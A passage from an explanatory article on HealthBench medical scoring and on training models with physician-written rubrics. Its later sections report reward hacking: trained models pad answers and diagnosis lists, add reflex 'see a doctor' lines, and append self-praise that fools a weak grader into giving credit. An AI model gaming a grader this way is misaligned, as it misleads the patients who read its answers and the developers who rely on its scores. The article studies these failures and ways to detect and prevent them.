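| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 24.3 | 92 | 80.6 |

All the low scores rose and all the high scores fell, as they would if the grader made more random mistakes. Such mistakes mostly add points when an answer meets few criteria and take points away when it meets nearly all of them. For o1, reversing about one verdict in eight at random would produce roughly both changes. This estimate ignores criteria that subtract points, and the reruns also differed in other ways. For example, Google had withdrawn the version of Gemini that OpenAI tested. But the standard errors were only about 2 percentage points, so the choice of 250 conversations can't explain most of the changes.

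A weak grader also makes models look more alike. The three models were 17 points apart on HealthBench Hard in the original results and only 6 apart in the rerun. A developer's model could therefore be much worse than its competitors' without the scores showing it.

### How physicians score on the test

OpenAI also had physicians write answers to HealthBench conversations. Some wrote without AI, and others could use answers from OpenAI's models.

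| Who wrote the answers | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 13 |
| Physicians with models from September 2024 | 31 |
| Physicians with models from April 2025 | 48 |
| Models from April 2025 alone | 49 |

Physicians probably scored only 13% on criteria their own profession wrote because writing a rubric and answering a patient are different tasks. A physician writing a rubric tries to think of everything a good answer could include. The same physician answering a worried person might write three sentences and wait for a reply, and so miss most of the points. Physicians also usually talk to patients and rarely write them long answers. The models scored almost four times as high, but this may not mean they are that much better than physicians.

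The last two rows are more informative because physicians started with long and fairly complete answers. By this measure, they did not improve on the answers from the April 2025 models. They may have had little to add, or the rubric may not have measured all of their contribution, since deleting a true but irrelevant paragraph rarely earns points and may lose some.

Later evidence makes it harder to dismiss the models' lead as an artefact of scoring. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that physicians themselves judged the answers in OpenAI's June 2026 comparison, and GPT-5.5 Instant beat the physician-written answers in all five categories. But those judges may also have liked longer answers, and the model was a year newer.

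### Why long answers score higher

Suppose a rubric has 60 positive points, and a model could add one more sentence to its answer. The sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points and a 1% chance of triggering a penalty of 8. On average it gains 0.5 points and loses 0.08, which raises the expected score by 0.7 percentage points. The same is true of each further sentence until the model runs out of relevant things to add. The score doesn't account for the reader's time unless a physician has written a criterion against rambling.

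Penalties don't reliably limit this, because physicians can only write them for mistakes they foresee, so a false statement that nobody expected may go unpenalised. Longer answers also give a model more chances to be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on ChatGPT conversations, not limited to health, in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims in each response.

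Since April 2026, OpenAI has reported scores adjusted for length. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, which make the same model write more or less, and estimated how many points the extra text brought in. The adjustment is a straight line:

adjusted score = raw score − rate × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

An answer of 2,000 characters, about 330 English words, keeps its raw score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them, at a rate that depends on the test.

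| Test | Points lost per extra 500 characters | Points lost at 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 |

Length affects scores least on Consensus, probably because models already meet about 95% of its criteria and have little to gain by writing more. The effect is largest on Hard, where models miss most of the points.

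GPT-5.1 shows why the length adjustment is necessary. Its raw score on HealthBench was 64.2, slightly above GPT-5's 63.1, but its answers were 45% longer. After adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7, so the small gain in raw score probably came from the longer answers.

The length adjustment deducts as many points for padding as for a life-saving warning of the same length, though the warning will usually gain more points than it loses. OpenAI estimated the size of the deduction from its own models, and another company's models may gain more or less from extra text. The linear formula is also wrong for very short answers. A blank reply meets no criteria, so its raw score is zero, but the formula would give it 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. If the physicians who scored 13% without AI wrote 500 characters on average, the adjustment would raise their score to 22%, still far behind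 the models. That length is only a guess, and the formula may not work for people at all.

### Raw and adjusted scores for recent models

Anthropic applied OpenAI's adjustment to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has newer scores for OpenAI's models.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
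|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1 | 57.8 | 73.4 | 59.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest raw scores on both tests, but GPT-6 Astra has the highest adjusted scores. On HealthBench, Opus 5 leads by 10.2 points before adjustment and trails by 0.5 after it. On Professional, it leads by 5.2 points before adjustment and trails by 4.9 after it.

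Opus 5's adjustment of 9.3 points on HealthBench implies that its answers averaged about 3,560 characters, roughly twice GPT-6 Astra's 1,760. On Professional, the adjustment of 13.6 points implies about 6,600 characters, or 1,100 words, compared with 3,185 for GPT-6 Astra. A specialist might want that much detail on a complicated case, but a doctor between appointments probably wouldn't. Elsewhere in its testing, Anthropic noted that Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than is desirable in some conversations about harm reduction.

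The two companies' scores aren't strictly comparable even after adjustment. Anthropic ran Opus 5 at its maximum effort setting and used an older Claude model, Opus 4.8, as the grader. A grader might give higher scores to answers written in the style of its own family of models, and the same bias could have affected OpenAI's results when it used GPT-4.1 to mark its own models. A developer could test for this by marking the same answers with graders from two companies. Given this uncertainty, the half-point gap on HealthBench isn't meaningful. The gap of nearly five points on Professional is more likely to be real, but a different grader or a different penalty for length could shrink it.

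### One model, several scores

Reported scores for the same model on HealthBench Hard can vary widely. When Meta announced Muse Spark, it reported 42.8 for that model and 40.1 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published a much lower score for GPT-5.4 the same year, and also lowered its earlier score for GPT-5.

| Model | Reported by | HealthBench Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | OpenAI, 2025 | 46.2 |
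| GPT-5 | OpenAI, April 2026 | 41.6 raw, 34.7 adjusted |
| Muse Spark | Meta, 2026 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Meta, 2026 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI, April 2026 | 30.3 raw, 29.1 adjusted |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | 34.2 raw, 36.6 adjusted |

OpenAI's adjusted scores, produced by the same procedure for both models, place GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead of GPT-5 on hard medical questions. Comparing one number from each announcement could make GPT-6 Astra look worse than GPT-5 was a year earlier.

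The length adjustment accounts for 6.9 points of GPT-5's drop. The other 4.6 points are the difference between two raw scores. Either the marking or the model may have changed between those scores, because OpenAI recomputed its older results in April 2026 with an updated version of the test, and it also compares new models with the latest versions of old ones.

The length adjustment can't explain the difference between the two figures for GPT-5.4, because OpenAI's raw score is also about 10 points below Meta's. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because Inspect Evals' standard errors of about 2 points on 250 conversations imply errors of about 1 point on the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard.

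Longer answers could explain the gap. GPT-5.4's answers averaged 2,161 characters in OpenAI's run, and OpenAI's estimated rate implies that another 1,250 characters would add 9.8 points. If Meta used a setting that made GPT-5.4 write about 3,400 characters, the extra length alone would account for the gap. A different grader could have a similar effect, since Inspect Evals' grader raised o1's score on HealthBench Hard by 10 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by more than 18.

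Meta's later practice suggests how such differences arise. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes running every model at its highest reasoning effort. On most tests outside coding and computer tasks, Meta gives each rival the higher of the rival's published score and the score Meta measured itself. This is generous to the rivals, but two numbers in the same chart may come from different graders and settings. By then Meta had switched to HealthBench Professional, with adjusted scores and GPT-5.4 at low effort as the grader.

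Muse Spark led GPT-5.4 by 2.7 points in the original announcement. At OpenAI's rate, answers that were 350 characters (about 60 words) longer would produce that lead. The score is therefore weak evidence that the 1,000 physicians who helped with Muse Spark's training data made it better than its rivals.

Simple mistakes can also affect the scores. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test. Disclosing the error was good practice, but outsiders would have had trouble spotting it themselves. For outsiders to check the scores, a developer would need to publish the grader, the effort setting, the average answer length and, ideally, the answers.

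### Whether HealthBench can still measure progress

OpenAI now says that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, the point beyond which differences in score mostly reflect flaws in the criteria and the marking. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, and reports that gains on Professional predicted gains on its other internal tests much better than gains on HealthBench did.

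The scores fit this explanation. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the adjusted score on HealthBench rose by only 0.6 points and the Consensus score stayed at about 95.5, while the adjusted score on Professional rose by 18.5 points. Models are unlikely to have improved so much on clinicians' questions without also improving on the public's.

OpenAI may have put more work into clinicians' tasks, or made its answers to the public shorter and less complete. GPT-6 Astra's answers on HealthBench are about 40% shorter than GPT-5's, and its raw score is 6.2 points lower, so it earns fewer of the points that physicians thought an answer deserved. The length adjustment more than makes up the difference, on the assumption that a shorter answer is worth the lost points. Whether this is true for someone with bloody phlegm depends on whether the model cut a repeated reassurance or the question about blood thinners.

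OpenAI could settle much of this by showing physicians both models' answers to the same HealthBench conversations, without saying which model wrote each one. If the physicians clearly preferred GPT-6 Astra's answers, the rubrics would be failing to measure a real improvement. If they had no preference, the flat scores would be accurate, and a switch to HealthBench Professional would draw attention away from the questions that most users ask.

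## Turning physicians' judgments into training

Developers can use a rubric to train a model as well as to test a finished one, with the rubric's score as the reward in reinforcement learning. They can also train a model on physicians' judgments by having it imitate answers that physicians wrote or edited, or learn from how physicians ranked answers.

### Imitating physicians' answers

Supervised fine-tuning goes through a physician's answer one token at a time. At each step, the software computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the physician's next token. If the physician wrote "go to hospital" and the model gave "hospital" a probability of 0.20 after "go to", the penalty is 1.61. The software then adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Raising the probability to 0.25 would lower the penalty to 1.39.

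Training on edited answers works the same way. The model wrote most of the text and already assigns it a high probability, so training penalises the model most for assigning a low probability to the physician's corrections.

Training a model to imitate example answers doesn't involve scoring its own attempts, which may be why the gains carry over poorly to new questions. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided HealthBench into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 held-out ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each training question, guided by the rubric and a clinician's ideal answer. The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights, to imitate these answers. Its score rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the training questions but showed no lasting improvement on the held-out ones.

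In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the experts' answers directly. It scored 20.4% on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, the lowest score among the six training methods they compared. The test may partly explain the low score. Physicians who wrote without AI scored only 13% on HealthBench, so a model that learned to write as briefly as they do would miss many points.

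Imitation is still useful preparation for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce good answers that the model already produces some of the time. In *Baichuan-M2* (2025), the Chinese developer Baichuan describes fine-tuning its medical model on 2 million examples, about a fifth of them medical, before reinforcement learning.

### Learning from rankings

A reward model gives each answer a number, and the gap between two answers' numbers predicts which one a physician would prefer:

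probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that physicians will split evenly between them. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that 73% would choose A. Training adjusts the scores to make the physicians' real choices more probable. If seven physicians in ten prefer A, the best-fitting gap is 0.85, so the reward model can represent divided opinion as a small difference in scores. The chatbot is then trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

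Ordinary users' preferences are a poor substitute for physicians' when ranking answers to medical questions. Lyu and colleagues took 7,034 medical questions from public collections in which users had picked the better of two answers, and had three physicians judge each pair. Physicians matched the users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time. The physicians also often disagreed with one another. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, which means that any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average.

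Gunjal and colleagues warn that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. If physicians often prefer the longer answer because it contains a warning, the reward model may learn to score answers higher for their length rather than for the warning.

There is little direct evidence on whether rankings or rubrics make better use of a physician's time. Lyu and colleagues collected both, but used the rankings only to help write the rubrics. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) added DPO to a rubric-based method and scored 17.5 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 36.4 without it. But a language model made the comparisons used for DPO, and only between answers with equal rubric scores, so the result is weak evidence about how useful physicians' rankings could be.

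### Using rubric scores as the reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the model often writes eight or sixteen answers to each question, and their rubric scores usually run from 0 to 1. Suppose four answers to the question about blood in phlegm score 0.30, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.70. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread around the mean, is 0.14. The software then computes an advantage for each answer:

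advantage = (score − mean) / standard deviation

| Score | Advantage | What the update does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −1.4 | Makes this answer's tokens less probable |
| 0.50 | 0 | Nothing |
| 0.50 | 0 | Nothing |
| 0.70 | +1.4 | Makes this answer's tokens more probable |

Each update gives every token in an answer the same weight, so it promotes the best answer's pleasantries as strongly as its warning about breathing. Over thousands of questions, pleasantries appear in good and bad answers alike, so their effects roughly cancel. The warning appears mostly in high-scoring answers, so it becomes more common. A limit on how far one update can change a token's probability keeps a lucky answer from having too much influence. The model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and most of the experiments below use it or a close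 variant.

Only differences in score between answers to the same question affect training. If a physician writes a criterion so demanding that all four answers fail it, the advantages stay the same, so the criterion wastes effort but does no harm. The grader does harm if it wrongly passes just one of the four answers, because that answer then gets a higher advantage than it should.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make that damage worse. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 also give advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, so a tiny grading error can affect training as much as a real difference in quality. *Baichuan-M2* leaves out the division, which would make the advantages in the original example −0.20, 0, 0 and +0.20.

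If all the answers to a question get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. In the training run that Zhu and colleagues analysed, such ties rose from 2.8% of questions in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. In most of these ties, every answer had a perfect score.

### What physicians' edits add

*ClinAlign* tests physicians' edits most directly. For each of the 7,034 questions, GPT-5.1 was given the majority preference of the three physicians and drafted a rubric. One physician suggested corrections and a second checked them, repeating this until both agreed. The physicians accepted three quarters of the rubrics in the first round. The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five minutes and $2.16 per question, apparently including the three preference judgments.

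Lyu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B separately on the drafts and on the edited rubrics. Physicians also helped them condense the edited rubrics into 119 reusable principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. One principle, for questions that might involve an emergency, is to use calm wording and give ordered next steps, including when and where to seek care. GPT-5.1 turned the relevant principles into a new rubric for each question. The last two columns below come from a separate benchmark, LLMEval-Med.

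| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Edited by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Built from principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Built from principles, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

Training with the draft rubrics alone raised the model's score on HealthBench Hard by 16.0 points, compared with 17.7 points with the rubrics that physicians had edited. The edits made a larger difference on the full HealthBench, where the gains were 6.3 points with the drafts and 10.4 with the edited rubrics. The paper suggests that physicians' edits made the model's safety behaviour more consistent, but the model trained with the drafts scored 3.6 points higher on the paper's own safety test.

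Rubrics built from principles did about as well as ones that physicians edited individually. Physicians seem to make the same corrections repeatedly, and a developer can write those down once and apply them to questions that no physician has seen. Physicians are still needed, because the principles came from their edits.

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics that physicians wrote from scratch with rubrics written by a model. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. In the rubric-based runs, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one mark out of 10.

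| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4 |
| Grader's mark, with no guidance | 23.9 |
| Grader's mark, after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

The physicians' rubrics came from HealthBench, so they should have had an advantage on a HealthBench test, but they did no better than rubrics that a model wrote from a good reference answer. The 1.1-point gap is too small to show that the model's rubrics were better, because models trained on what seems to be the same kind of model-written rubric scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another in the same paper. Scores fell by about 4 points when the model wrote rubrics without a reference answer, which is better evidence that expert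 guidance helps. A physician may be able to provide that guidance by writing one good answer instead of ten criteria.

Zhu and colleagues used models instead of physicians to write and edit criteria. Three models from different companies each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question, and a fourth model kept only those that all three had proposed in some form. A version of Qwen3-4B trained with these consensus rubrics scored 32.7 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 when a single model wrote the rubrics. Two medical experts, who didn't know where the criteria came from, each rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of a single model's. However, they reviewed only 17 questions, and all three models can make the same mistake.

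The final version of this method scored 39.0, while Lyu and colleagues got 22.9 with physicians' edits. But the two teams used different questions and trained for different lengths of time, so we can't conclude from these scores that physicians are unnecessary.

For M2, Baichuan had models draft rubric criteria, and its in-house clinicians chose the ones that suited each case and weighted them from −10 to 10. Other models expanded these examples into a larger set, which Baichuan used to train a rubric generator. Baichuan reports that the generator's rubrics were 92.7% consistent with the clinicians', but it counted two criteria as consistent if they concerned the same general dimension, such as diagnostic accuracy. The paper doesn't compare M2 with a version trained without the clinicians' choices.

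These experiments suggest that automatic rubrics provide most of the gain in benchmark scores and physicians' edits add less. The results may not carry over to the strongest models. Qwen3-4B began at about 5% on HealthBench Hard, and GPT-5.1, a far stronger model, drafted the rubrics used to train it. A developer training its best model has no stronger one to draft the rubrics, so physicians might contribute more.

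Average scores may also understate the value of the edits. If a physician corrects a dangerous dose in one rubric out of a thousand, the average will barely change, but the correction could matter a great deal to a patient.

Chance is another problem, because a training run depends on random numbers, set by a "seed", that affect the order of the questions and the answers the model writes. Zhu and colleagues trained each version of their model with only one seed, and the *ClinAlign* comparison gives a single figure for each kind of rubric. Repeating the runs is feasible with small models. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and averaged the results over five seeds.

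Physicians' contribution at the large developers is harder to judge. Neither Meta's announcement of Muse Spark nor OpenAI's posts about its physician network include an ablation, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the physicians' work from that of a bigger model or better general training.

### Padding and long lists of diagnoses

Reinforcement learning on rubrics can raise the score without making the answers better, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical questions with automatically generated rubrics and a good grader. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they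 judged overall quality without it.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They became much longer and contained more false claims. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and less than 9% to criteria that check whether the content is true or penalise something unwanted. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are better balanced, at 76% and 22.5%, but they still mostly reward inclusion. No physicians took part in the comparison, so they might still have preferred the longer answers.

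A model can pad a medical answer with a long list of diagnoses. A reply about blood in phlegm might mention bronchitis, pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung cancer, a clot in the lung and several rarer diseases, because any of them could match a criterion. The reader can't tell which are likely. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports a similar problem in Baichuan's M2 model. Once M2 met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to gain the remaining points, which raised the risk of false statements.

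Baichuan first tried a bonus for brevity: 4 divided by the square root of the answer's length. If length is counted in tokens, a 1,600-token answer would earn 0.10 and a 400-token answer 0.20. To stop the model from simply writing less, Baichuan applied the bonus only when about four fifths of the answers to a question scored above a set threshold, and never gave it to the worst fifth. Baichuan reports that M2's answers became shorter while its HealthBench score continued to rise.

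Zhu and colleagues instead changed how the grader treats mistakes. An ordinary grader gives zero for both missing and wrong facts, so a wrong guess scores no worse than an omission. In their version, a correct statement scores +1, a missing one 0 and a wrong one −1. Suppose a long answer gets two of three criteria right and one wrong, while a short answer gets one right and omits the other two. The ordinary method scores them 2/3 and 1/3, but the new one gives both 1/3. The change raised the HealthBench Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4.

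For M3, a model with 235 billion weights, Baichuan added a separate fact-checker. It splits each answer into individual claims, searches medical sources for evidence and labels each one supported, refuted or uncertain. A simple penalty for the share of unsupported claims didn't work well, because the model could dilute its errors with true but trivial statements or avoid the penalty by saying little. Baichuan therefore merged repeated claims, gave more weight to those central to the answer, and mostly withheld the penalty until the rubric score passed 0.75.

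| M3 training | HealthBench | Refuted claims (%) | Uncertain claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fact-checking reward | 66.2 | 4.68 | 3.64 |
| With the fact-checking reward | 65.1 | 2.45 | 2.07 |

Losing about one point on HealthBench to cut refuted claims by nearly half looks like a good trade. However, Baichuan measured the errors with a more careful version of the checker that supplied the reward, so an independent test might find a smaller improvement. To save time, the training system also reused earlier verdicts on claims with similar wording. Baichuan acknowledges that this could cause the system to treat two slightly different drug doses as the same.

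Fact-checking also can't do much about the list of diagnoses, since every disease on it can cause bloody phlegm. The rubric would need a criterion such as "Puts the most likely causes first", or a penalty for rare causes that nothing in the question suggests. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written penalties made no difference, with scores of 37.2% with and without them. They suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes will matter, which often takes human expertise. If they are right, writing penalties may be a better use of physicians' time than writing more criteria for what to include.

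### Reflex referral to a doctor

"See a doctor if you are concerned" is safe, true and easy to add to any answer, and a grader may give it credit even when it doesn't help the person who asked. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) describe a patient who asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions and gave no schedule, but the grader still marked the criterion as met.

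To see how common this was, the researchers took 1,000 answers that a grader had marked correct during training and had another model delete the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o mini, a cheap grader, still passed 82.0% of the criteria it had passed before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini still passed 69.8%. These graders were mostly responding to the overall meaning of the answer.

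A model's reward can be misleading even when physicians write the grading criteria. Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench, and its reward rose whichever of two graders they used. But its scores from three stronger models, which applied the rubrics more strictly, kept falling.

To fix this, they have the grader give three marks for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether there is evidence to support it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. The method also rewrites vague criteria during training. For example, "considers the patient's location" would become "asks for the patient's location", so that a passing remark about regions no longer counts. By the end of training, the system had revised 45% of the HealthBench criteria it used, some more than once.

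With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 13.0 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. But a different variant of GRPO scored 13.3 without any of these additions. Each result comes from only one training seed. When the researchers trained a fresh model on the final rubrics without revising them further, it scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. Better-worded criteria alone may not be enough, and the criteria may need to change as the model finds new ways to satisfy them.

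Baichuan brought human experts into that process for M3, after finding that fixed rubrics had led to wordy answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details. A model searches for answers that score well but have hidden faults, and drafts a new criterion against each fault. Experts check the draft, and Baichuan uses it only if the fault is common, then retires it once M3 stops making the mistake. The ablations in *Baichuan-M3* don't isolate the effect of this step.

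A penalty for referrals needs careful wording. Bloody phlegm is often a reason to see a doctor, and a model that learned to avoid referrals altogether would be more dangerous than one that made too many. Wording such as "Refers the user to a doctor without answering the question" describes the fault without discouraging necessary referrals.

### Flattering the grader

A model can also write for the grader instead of the patient. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which models added long evaluations of their own answers, which led the grader to give credit. A medical answer might end, "This answer covers all the important warning signs." He and colleagues then added criteria that penalise such statements.

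A model can exploit a weak grader without praising itself. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model with two graders and tracked the criteria that each one newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong if three stronger judges all rejected it. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the share of wrong marks on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

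The gap between the two graders had looked much smaller on medical answers written before training. On those answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with the stronger judges on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. Training widened the gap because the model kept producing the kinds of answers that the grader wrongly passed. A developer that checks its grader only on ordinary answers will therefore underestimate the problem, and should check it again on answers from late in training.

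The errors fell into three groups of roughly equal size. Suppose a criterion is "Says that chest pain and trouble breathing both need emergency care". The grader might pass an answer that mentions only trouble breathing, one that never mentions emergency care but seems to imply it, or a general paragraph about lung problems because the topic matches. Splitting the criterion in two, one for each symptom, would stop the grader from giving full credit to an answer that covers only one.

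A stronger grader gave better results but cost much more to run. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the trained model's HealthBench score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The scores GPT-4o mini gave during training kept rising throughout, so they did not reveal that training had gone on too long. With GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended, at 31.6%.

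The researchers also found a cheaper warning sign that training has stopped helping. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared the probability the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. While training is working, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks, because the model increasingly writes as if it had the rubric. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. A developer can therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, without paying for a panel of stronger judges.

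### Loss of other skills

Training on medical rubrics can make a model worse at things the rubrics don't cover. Zhu and colleagues measured this with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those on length and format.

| Version of the model | HealthBench Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.3 | 87.3 |
| Rubrics written by GPT-5 Mini | 26.0 | 82.3 |
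| Consensus rubrics | 32.7 | 45.3 |
| Consensus rubrics, with a penalty for wrong statements | 36.4 | 44.4 |
| The same, with tie-breaking | 39.0 | 74.7 |

The consensus rubrics improved the medical score but nearly halved the instruction-following score. Following instructions matters in medicine too, for example when a parent asks for the answer in two sentences or a nurse needs a note in a fixed format.

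The tie-breaking step seems to have repaired most of the damage. When all eight answers to a question had the same score, a language model compared them in pairs, and the better answer in each pair got a positive advantage. Verdicts counted only if they stayed the same when the order was reversed, to guard against a preference for whichever answer came first.

But it is hard to see how this step could have produced a gain of 30 points when it changed the update for only 90 of the run's roughly 15,500 groups of answers. Ordinary variation between training runs is at least as plausible an explanation, and the experiment can't rule it out because it used only one seed per version.

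Baichuan tried to prevent the loss. During an early stage of M2's training, it mixed medical, general and mathematical text in a ratio of 2:2:1, and penalised the model when its predictions on the general and mathematical text differed from the original model's. For M3, it trained separate models for patient history-taking, health advice and general abilities, then trained a single model to reproduce the skills of all three.

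Combining specialists can also cause losses, because learning from one may overwrite what the model learned from another. In an ablation that combined the history-taking and health-advice specialists, Baichuan compared standard imitation with a gentler version that stops adjusting a token's probability once it is at least as high as the specialist's. History-taking scores were almost the same, at 73.7 and 73.5, but the gentler version scored 38.5 on HealthBench Hard, against 33.2 for the standard version.

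Medical training doesn't always harm other skills. In the *ClinAlign* experiment, training on physician-edited rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score on a general creative writing test from 13.2 to 55.3. But a language model grades that test, so some of the gain may come from habits that raise scores with such graders.

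## Deciding what the model should do when it is unsure

A rubric can reward a model for admitting doubt, but the panel first has to decide which doubts the model should mention and what it should do about them. Both decisions depend on where the doubt comes from.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Sometimes the user's message lacks a fact that would change the advice. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, notes that patients don't always know which details matter. In one example, a patient asked how to lower a lab value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called the problem genetic and not something to act on. The model should ask for missing facts like this. If a fact can only come from an examination or a scan, the model should refer the user to someone who can do one.

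In other cases the user has given all the relevant details, but medicine has no settled answer. Too few people have vaped long enough for anyone to know how much forty years of vaping raises the risk of lung cancer, and asking the user more questions won't change that. The model should explain what researchers do and don't know, and what it would be sensible to do in the meantime.

The model may also not know something that is well established in medicine. For example, the maximum dose of an uncommon drug is printed in its leaflet, but the model may not have learned it reliably. It should look the dose up, or say that it doesn't know and suggest asking a pharmacist. The claim that "the evidence is limited" would be false here. Training could easily encourage this mistake, because the phrase sounds responsible and a grader that doesn't know the dose may reward it.

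### Ways to respond

A user might write, "I've coughed up some blood and I take a blood thinner. Should I skip tonight's dose?" The model can respond in at least five ways, and it can do each well or badly.

| Response | Done well | Done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "How much blood was there, and are you short of breath?" | Asks twelve questions, starting with family history |
| Answer conditionally | "If it was more than a few streaks, or you have trouble breathing, call an ambulance. If not, phone your doctor or an urgent advice line before tonight's dose." | "If it's serious, get help. If not, rest." |
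| State the uncertainty | "I can't tell from here whether an infection or the drug is causing the bleeding, so a doctor needs to check." | "Everyone is different, and medicine is complex." |
| Send to care | "Because you take a blood thinner, speak to a doctor today, even if the bleeding has stopped." | "See a doctor if you are concerned." |
| Abstain | "I don't know if you can safely skip a dose, because it depends on why you take it. Ask your prescriber or a pharmacist before you change anything." | "I can't give medical advice." |

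When a model is unsure, a good reply would probably combine several elements, such as safety advice and questions, with the most urgent first, but a model can combine them badly. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) give the example of a user who told ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply recommended sitting down and sipping water, listed about a dozen symptoms that called for an ambulance, went through the common causes, and only then asked whether the room was spinning and whether the user could walk steadily. Each part was reasonable, but a dizzy person would have struggled to work out what to do next. The researchers think the reply should have been mainly questions, with brief safety advice.

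### When to send someone to hospital

A model can rarely be sure that someone does or doesn't have an emergency, so it needs a rule for how much risk justifies a referral. Let p be the probability of an emergency, C_false the cost of a needless visit and C_miss the cost of a missed emergency. Referring the person costs C_false if there is no emergency, and not referring costs C_miss if there is one. The expected costs are:

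referring: (1 − p) × C_false

not referring: p × C_miss

Referring is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

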